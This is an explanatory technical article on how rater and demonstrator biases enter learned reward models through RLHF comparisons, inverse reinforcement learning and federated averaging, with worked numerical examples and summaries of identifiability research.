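# How biases in human demonstrations and feedback enter learned reward models, and how they are corrected

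## How rewards are learned from people, and why bias differs from noise

A reward model is a function, learned from human data, that gives a behaviour or response a numerical score. Developers use it in place of human judgement in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to favour whatever scores well. Many chat assistants have been trained with a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

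People make mistakes when they give demonstrations and feedback. Some of these mistakes are random, but others consistently err in one direction, and a reward model fitted to them can learn the error as a preference. Researchers have studied this problem in robotics, language models and, more recently, federated learning, where a shared model is trained while the data stay with their owners.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

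Engineers can write a reward by hand when the goal is easy to measure, as with the score in a video game, but most goals are harder to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

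One way to learn a reward is from demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that best explains these records. If a driver always slows down near schools, a reward that penalises speed near children explains her driving better than one that only penalises travel time. IRL needs a person who can perform the task, which is a problem when the task is controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. It is also limited in principle, because different combinations of goals and habits can explain the same behaviour.

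The alternative is to collect preference comparisons, in which a person only chooses between two behaviours or responses. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and answered in three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Professional workforces now produce the comparisons for the most popular language models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

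### The Boltzmann model

Either route needs a human model, an assumption that links what a person wants to what the person does or chooses. Without one, a click on answer A is only a click. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person who picks option $c$ from a set $C$:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

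Here $r$ is the reward and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. If three routes across a room have rewards 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 3 the person takes the best route 95% of the time, and at β = 0 the person chooses at random.

Jeon and colleagues observe that demonstrations and comparisons are the same rule applied to different sets. In a comparison, $C$ holds the two options shown. In a demonstration, it holds every trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) that the person could have produced. They illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. If two paths both reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, comparing them gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the demonstrator also rejected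 all the paths that end somewhere else. However, nobody observes which options the demonstrator had in mind. If a driver takes the long way round because she has never heard of the shortcut, an algorithm that includes the shortcut in $C$ will infer that she prefers the long way.

The Boltzmann rule assumes that people rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, more often make ones that lose little, and are not systematically influenced by anything except reward. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that adds no further structure) for a person whose choices come within some margin of the best reward on average. It is a sensible default when nothing else is known about the person's errors, but a poor one otherwise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that the rule does not fit beginners, because it describes an inability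 to optimise the true reward, while beginners are still finding out what the reward is. In the paper's alternative, the learner applies the rule to an estimate that approaches the true reward over time.

A second assumption is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that with three or more options, the exponential form follows if better options are more likely to be chosen and the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. The odds of *a* over *b*, times the odds of *b* over *c*, must equal the odds of *a* over *c*, while the differences in value add. The function from differences to odds must therefore turn sums into products, and only an exponential does that. Pitis offers these axioms as a standard for artificial agents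 and acknowledges that they can fail. Given eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, the rule puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. A person who sees two ideas, one of them worded ten ways, would be unlikely to choose that way.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options the Boltzmann formula collapses into something simpler. The log-odds of preferring A to B equal β times the difference in reward, and if β disappears into the scale of the rewards, what remains is the Bradley–Terry model:

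$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting the function $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change them.

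Choices don't determine the reward scale either. Pitis notes that they determine only the product of β and the scale, so careful people with mild preferences and careless people with strong ones produce the same data. Paired choices also don't single out this S-shaped curve. With two options, any increasing function of the difference in reward satisfies the independence condition, and the logistic function is a convenient convention.

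The more important assumption is that each response has a single score, which is the same for everybody. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 88.1% of the time, even if they don't.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. Under the original formula, a single mistake on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. With the adjustment, it adds about 3.

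### One case of noise and one of bias

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a reward difference of 1. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose A 73.1% of the time, and fitting the model to their choices recovers the difference of 1. We can now corrupt these labels in two ways.

| What happens to the labels | A wins | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| A random 20% of them flip | 63.9% | 0.57 |
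| Every rater feels a pull of 1.5 towards B | 37.8% | −0.50 |

Random flips weaken the preference but don't reverse it. If the flip rate is known, the original preference can be recovered. In this example, subtracting the 20% flip rate from 63.9% and dividing by 0.6 gives the original 73.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same correction built into a training loss, where the divisor is 1 − 2ε for a flip rate ε. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero, because labels that are right half the time contain no information. Below 0.5, noise mainly adds the expense of collecting more labels. Here, the corrected estimate needs about 3.3 times as many labels to be as precise as one from clean data.

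The pull towards B, unlike noise, acts on every rater in the same direction. It might come from B being longer, more flattering or better formatted. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the fitted difference runs from about −0.9 to −0.1. With 10,000, it runs from −0.54 to −0.46, so the extra labels only narrow the estimate around the wrong answer. Adjusting β doesn't help either, because a lower β turns −0.5 into −1 or −2 and no positive β makes the difference positive. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the standard practice of fixing one β for everyone because it treats all departures from the reward, including biases like this one, as uniform random noise. The paper opens with an old example from psychology. Told about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, most people judge it more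 probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, and asking another thousand people would not correct the error.

Experiments support the claim that random errors do relatively little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced increasing shares of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed answers. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 75.7% with half, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them.

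The amount of noise in real datasets is much less clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that most annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise rates of 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, all three labelled by humans. If every pair in SHP had a 47.77% chance of being flipped, the dataset would be nearly worthless, because the 73.1% in the worked case would shrink to 51%. More plausibly, the flip rate varies across pairs, which would make a correction with a single rate only approximate. The same paper notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Where there is no objective answer, the number of "noisy" labels also depends heavily on what counts as an error.

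Bias can shift a learned reward even when it affects only some raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, whose chance of preferring a soothing answer rises by 15 percentage points. The overall win rate moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward difference from 0 to 0.12. This shift remains even if the raters' errors are independent. If the errors are also correlated, as they might be in a team with one employer and one schedule, 1,000 raters can provide as little information as 48 independent ones, so the estimate is both biased and less precise than it looks. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet confirmed the hypothesis in real preference data. They show how small a bias can enter the reward, and optimisation can then enlarge it.

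A consistent habit harms the reward only when it correlates with something about the responses. A rater with a pull of 1.5 towards whichever answer comes first is as biased as the raters in the table. But if a coin flip decides the order, the bias becomes noise. A then wins 65.1% of the time, and the fitted difference is 0.62, with the right sign.

### Where bias can enter

The most obvious source of bias is the person giving the answers. Besides making errors of reasoning like the one about Linda, people give answers when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts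 and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing errors that cancelled out would not cause such shifts. However, some of the change may reflect the views of the removed annotators rather than their carelessness, so it doesn't establish that the remaining verdicts are correct.

The task can mislead even annotators who are perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and that repeating the question won't reveal this because each will give the same answer again. The choice of annotators also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the scarcity of representative datasets to the cost of annotation and the heavy reliance on crowdworkers. Biases from any of these sources end up in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found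 superficial features unevenly spread between the responses people chose and those they rejected, which is enough for a reward model to start relying on them.

Even when raters answer honestly, a wrong assumption about how they judge can bias the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues sum the reward over a clip, which assumes that raters give every step equal weight. A rater might instead judge mostly by the ending. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates such a rater, alongside random mistakes, by giving each earlier step a smaller weight. For example, the weight might fall by a fifth with each step back from the end of a ten-step clip. A clip worth 1 point in each of its first five steps and nothing after has a true total of 5, while a clip worth nothing until its last five steps and 0.6 in each of those has a true total of 3. The rater scores them 1.1 and 2.0, and so prefers the worse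 clip every time.

A less obvious source of bias is the existing language model from which developers usually build a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that this starting point affects which values the reward model favors. They compared scores for one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. More careful annotation would not have caught this difference, because it came from the underlying language models. In the team's own training runs, the gap narrowed with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed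 from the others after that many.

Bias can enter last when people's judgments are combined into one score per response. That score cannot show that six people in ten like an answer and four dislike it, and the RLHF textbook still lists as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or signal.

### One round of federated averaging

Everything so far assumes that the comparisons are stored in one place, which is often impossible. A comparison made in daily use contains the user's question and reaction to the answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that most people are unwilling to share these, and that collecting them without explicit consent may breach European and Californian privacy law. Federated learning instead sends the model to each holder of data, called a client, such as a phone or a hospital.

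The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server sends the current shared model to a random subset of clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes, and sends back the changed model but none of the examples. The server averages the copies, weighting each by the number of examples used to train it, and the result is the shared model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues found that the common starting point matters. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts gave a bad model, while averaging two trained from the same start gave a model better than either.

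In a simple case, the reward model has a single parameter, the difference in reward between answers A and B. One client has 300 comparisons and trains its copy to 1.0. Another has 100 comparisons from biased raters and trains its copy to −0.5. The server weights each value by the client's share of the comparisons, which gives 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.625. If the two counts were swapped, the average would be −0.125, so the error of a client with more data can spread to everyone.

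Keeping the examples on users' devices does not guarantee that they stay private. McMahan and colleagues warn that when the model is a simple one based on word counts, the update a device sends can reveal exactly which words the user has typed. Private data is harder to recover from the updates of large neural networks, which are summed over many examples, but attacks are still possible.

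## What can be inferred from a biased demonstrator

An algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations has to assume how well the person plans. If the person plans differently, the algorithm can only adjust the reward to fit the demonstrations, so the planning error becomes an error in the inferred reward.

### The discounting example

Suppose a woman reaches a fork in a path. One branch leads to a reward of 3 after one step, and the other to a reward of 10 after four steps. She is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value to her. The near reward is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to her and the far one 10 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.63, so she takes the near one.

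An algorithm that knows the near reward is 3 now has to infer the far reward, *x*. It assumes a discount factor of 0.95. On that assumption, her choice implies that

$$0.95 \times 3 > 0.95^4 \times x, \quad \text{so} \quad x < \frac{3}{0.95^3} \approx 3.5$$

With the right discount factor, the same choice would only imply that *x* is below 24, which is true.

Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes the near branch 71% of the time, and the only value of *x* that reproduces this frequency under the wrong discount factor is 2.4. A patient system trained on this reward would take the near branch, worth 2.85 to it, and pass up a branch that is really worth 8.1. Even if both rewards were one step away, it would choose the 3, while the woman would usually choose the other reward.

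A wrong reward can fit the data perfectly, so the developer gets no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy (a rule for acting in each situation) that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the maximum-entropy model under some reward. This model is a version of the Boltzmann rule for sequences of actions. If the model is wrong, the algorithm still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

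### Which way each bias distorts the reward

Other biases work the same way. In each row of this table, a person makes a choice and an algorithm infers the size of the larger prize. The algorithm assumes that the person has a discount factor of 0.95, holds correct beliefs and makes no errors.

| Bias | The person's choice | True prize | Inferred prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 3 after one step over 10 after four | 10 | below 3.5 |
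| Inconsistent discounting | 5 after one step over 10 after four, but the 10 when both are ten steps further off | 10 | below 5.8, then above 5.8 |
| Optimism | a 50% chance of 6 over a sure 4 | 6 | above 8 |
| Risk aversion | a sure 4 over a 50% chance of 10 | 10 | below 8 |
| Illusion of control | a goal of 3 beyond lava over a safe 1 | 3 | above 4.2 |

The person with inconsistent discounting discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by one plus its delay. When the 5 is one step away and the 10 is four steps away, the 5 is worth 2.5 to her and the 10 is worth 2. Ten steps further back, the 10 is worth more. Under a fixed discount factor, adding ten steps to both delays can't change the choice, so no single value for the larger reward explains both decisions. A Boltzmann learner would treat the conflict as noise and estimate a value somewhere in between. Demonstrations made close to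 the smaller reward would lower that estimate.

The optimist believes the gamble succeeds 80% of the time. The algorithm infers that the prize is above 8, because only then would the gamble be worth taking for someone who knew the true odds. Risk aversion pushes the estimate down instead.

The last row simplifies an experiment from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The route to the goal takes four steps past lava, with a 30% chance of a fatal slip at each, so the true chance of arriving is 24%. A person who believes the chance of a slip is only 10% thinks the chance of arriving is 66% and sets off. Psychologists call this overconfidence in one's own actions the illusion of control. Hong and colleagues model it by raising each outcome's probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, a person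 believes that an action with a 70% chance of working as intended has an 84% chance. Other false beliefs can distort the inferred reward in other directions.

Some of these may not be errors. Someone who turns down the gamble may dislike risk, in which case a system acting for her should avoid risk too. Psychologists studying the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice, found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some participants changed their minds after hearing arguments.

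### Planners, rewards and Occam's razor

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot determine an irrational person's preferences. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the algorithm knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R)$ equals the observed policy.

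Every reward function can be paired with some planner so that the two together produce the observed policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward it is given. If a system cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Results like this are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. They find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. Applied to the woman at the fork, these are:

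- She wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs what she does.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1 and all others 0, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

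Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair reproduces her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs above come close to this minimum because they consist of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. A fourth pair puts a minus sign in front of both her true planner and her true reward. The signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish her true reward from its negative.

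The paper also conjectures that the true pair of planner and reward is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which parts of behaviour count as mistakes, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. This conjecture is the least secure part of the argument. If the brain computes with something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might run through them. Even then, the true pair would only tie with the others for simplicity, including the pair with both planner and reward negated.

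Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Someone could design a programming language in which the true pair has a very short name, but they would need to know the true pair first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the first absurd pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but a new absurd pair could get around this by using one of the three in some situations and another in the rest.

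### Assumptions that would narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning a reward requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, and that these assumptions cannot be learned from observation. People infer each other's wishes all the time, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The weak assumption that people don't systematically defeat their own aims excludes the woman who hates everything she does and the pair with the minus signs. It doesn't exclude the woman who wants to do exactly what she does, and neither would a stricter standard of rationality, because she is already perfectly rational. Excluding her requires an assumption about rewards, such as that they attach to outcomes and not to actions. Excluding the woman who wants nothing requires a further assumption that the planner responds to the reward in some specified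 way.

We can infer much more if we assume a type of planner. Suppose we know that the woman discounts at a fixed rate and makes no errors, but we don't know the rate. We have her choose between the unknown prize at various delays and a nearer reward, first of 3 and then of 1. If the true prize is 10 and her discount factor is 0.5, she prefers the prize to the 3 when it is one step further away but not two, and to the 1 when it is three steps further away but not four. These four choices put her discount factor between 0.33 and 0.69 and the prize between 4.3 and 27. The prize's range is wide, but it contains the true value and excludes the earlier answer of 3.5. If she actually discounted hyperbolically, we would be estimating a fixed rate that doesn't exist. All methods that fit the planner to data depend on some assumption of this kind.

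Examining how a person reasons could also help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. We could distinguish them by checking whether her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. However, we would need to know what the algorithm's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

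### Which modelling errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors leave the inferred reward usable when the assumed type of planner is slightly wrong. They consider two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a system cannot reach the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

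The Boltzmann model does fairly well on the weaker standard, recovering the best policies from anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, even if the frequencies don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The woman at the fork fails this condition because she takes the worse branch most often. If the ranking of all policies must also be correct, the only harmless error is a wrong β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error.

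None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. The reason is an ambiguity that remains even when the human model is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each state:

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

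Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next one and γ is the discount factor. The change adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. After discounting, the two cancel, so a person with reward *R′* behaves the same as one with reward *R*.

Two changes to a reward function can cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller who can reach a destination directly or via a stopover. Suppose we add 95 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later 100 is worth 95, so the changes cancel. At 0.94 it is worth only 94, so the stopover gains a point. If the changes were a hundred times larger, it would gain 100 points, which could outweigh everything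 else in the reward. We therefore can't tell the original reward from the altered ones by observing behaviour at 0.95, even though they can favour different routes at 0.94.

No error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe in every case. The 2024 paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are reversed. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about the usual distance between two unrelated rewards. The same holds for errors about how the world responds to actions. Economists' estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors in the discount factor are hard to avoid.

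Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. When β = 1, someone who values A 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point makes one look like the other. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't prevent this, because a reward can combine a large potential, which has no effect on behaviour, with a tiny real preference.

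These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. A reward function that gives +9,500 for reaching a stopover and −10,000 for leaving it would be unusual for anyone to have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of the negative results could disappear if the set of possible rewards were smaller. In an extreme case, where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. It is hard, however, to shrink the set without excluding the true reward.

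### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues ask whether a more accurate model of the human reliably produces a more accurate reward. Their reward function has unknown parameters θ, such as the value of a goal, which they fit by maximum likelihood. They measure the human model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities.

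Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. When actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. Their construction gives this person an irrational attraction to a tiny region around exactly the actions in the data, and only under her true reward. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a real bias that resembles it.

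Their positive result needs the model to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't switch her to vanilla. Under this condition, and if the data single out one value of θ,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between model and person)}$$

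where $\hat\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ is the true one and *c* measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. No model can predict a person better on average than her own policy does. Moving from the true parameter to the best-fitting one can therefore improve the wrong model's average log-likelihood by at most the divergence. By log-concavity, a gap of distance *d* between them is worth at least $cd^2/2$, so *d* cannot be large when the divergence is small. If choices barely depend on θ, then *c* is close to zero and the bound says little.

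The condition can fail even in a simple environment. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases. For short-sightedness, it grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the constant can be very large. At the fork, with two actions and a largest reward of 10, the bound is 720, while the actual divergence is about 3. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but not how large it will be in practice.

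The experiments show more about the size of the reward error. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction at each step. The person underestimated this chance, or discounted future rewards too heavily, by increasing amounts. Small divergences between the model's behaviour and the person's produced small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same misjudgement changed behaviour more in some layouts than in others.

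The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated players either misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed these flights were competent would tend to place the pad short of its real position. The researchers tested a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy. The larger the share of the imitation policy in a model, the smaller its error in locating the pad.

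This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The series of models ended at the same policy that stood in for the players, so it led directly to the right answer. Real improvements to a human model might fix one bias but leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Pooling ten players also hides differences between them, and every experiment inferred only a single number.

### How the results fit together

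The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, which excludes the potentials behind Skalse and Abate's results on discounting. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. These criticisms limit the theorem more than the experiments, where an error in the position of a landing pad is meaningful in itself. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that in some environments even a small error in the reward would cause a large loss.

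The fork shows how much depends on the number of unknowns. If the far reward is the only unknown and the woman follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the estimate declines smoothly as the assumed discount factor moves away from the true 0.5:

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred far reward (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 0.51 | 9.7 |
| 0.55 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 |

A slightly wrong model does little harm here, and improving it always helps. If every step along both branches could have its own unknown reward, bonuses and penalties of any size could cancel out in the data, and there would be no guarantee even at 0.51. An approximate human model is therefore a reasonable basis for learning a few weights on features known to matter, but a much weaker one for training a neural network that can assign a reward to anything. The worst-case theorems do not show, however,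 that such a network would usually go wrong.

Hong and colleagues could measure their errors because they knew where the landing pad was. For people's actual preferences, there is no known answer to check against, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that observing the same people more would not provide one.

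## Choosing and fitting a model of the demonstrator

A developer cannot separate what a person wants from how badly she plans just by watching her. The developer also needs other information, such as knowledge of her bias, tasks whose reward is already known, or demonstrations from other people whose errors differ from hers. The more the developer knows about the bias, the more specific the model of the demonstrator can be.

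### Writing a known bias into the planner

A developer who knows how someone's planning goes wrong can build the same fault into the planner that the algorithm assumes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this by altering the Bellman update, the standard rule for working out how good each state is:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

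The value of a state is the expected reward of the best action there plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Repeatedly updating the values with this rule until they stop changing gives the optimal plan. Changing one part of the rule gives a planner that is flawed in a particular way.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average weighted towards better actions | Noisy choice |
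| Probabilities *P* | Raise them to a power and rescale | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities *P* | Inflate those of good outcomes | Optimism |
| Reward *r* | Compress large amounts and weight losses differently from gains | Distorted view of gains and losses |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replace it with something closer to their maximum | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or stop after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

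The algorithm then runs the altered planner on every candidate reward and favours the candidates that would have produced the observed actions.

Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, where they could set both the true reward and the bias. They generated 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and simulated eight biased planners at various strengths of bias. They gave the algorithm the correct model of each planner and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward. They had expected a perfectly rational planner's behaviour to reveal the most about the reward. After 30 steps, seven of the eight biased planners revealed more than the rational one at some strength of bias. The exception was the planner with a distorted view of gains and losses. At many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, biased planners revealed less than the rational one.

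The fork in the path shows how a bias can help us infer rewards. Suppose the far reward is either 10 or 30. A patient person takes the far branch in both cases, so we can't infer the reward from her choice. The short-sighted woman takes the near branch if the far reward is 10, but the far branch if it is 30, because 30 is worth 1.9 to her after discounting and the near reward is worth only 1.5. Anyone who knows her discount factor can therefore infer from her choice whether the far reward is 10 or 30.

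Random mistakes can be informative too. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth 0, a rational person takes the first whenever θ is positive. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 88% of the time when θ is 2, so someone who watches her make the same choice often enough can estimate θ from her error rate.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others and the algorithm had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the algorithm's estimate was barely better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was large. With this driver, the algorithm in effect gave the true weight a probability of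 about 50%, compared with 25% for a guess. The researchers suggest that people might be trained to demonstrate short-sightedly, but they haven't tried this with real users.

All of this assumes the right model of the demonstrator, and a wrong one can make the algorithm's estimates worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Suppose an algorithm considers far rewards of 2 and 10 equally likely, the true reward is 10, and the woman takes the near branch. With her real discount factor of 0.5 and β = 1, the algorithm lowers the probability of 10 slightly, from 50% to 47%. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the probability of 10 drops to 0.6%. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, an algorithm that treated biased planners as merely noisy could also end up with estimates worse than its starting assumptions. This loss was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled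 bias and another.

The model doesn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, an algorithm that modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. The same was true of an algorithm that modeled the person as short-sighted but confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. Skalse and Abate's worst cases for a wrong discount factor are less of a concern here, because only three reward values were unknown.

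People have several biases at once, and the strength of each can change with the situation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume one type of bias, limited foresight, and learn how it varies. They train several planners on one shared reward. Each planner adds up reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network weights the planners according to the person's situation.

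They tested this on 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-driving game. In episodes held back from training, the method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing game, against 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the driving game it predicted 71.8%, against 62.9%. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with players' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that it measured a real difference between players. But the learned reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the predictions improved because the model of planning was better, and they don't show that the reward became more accurate.

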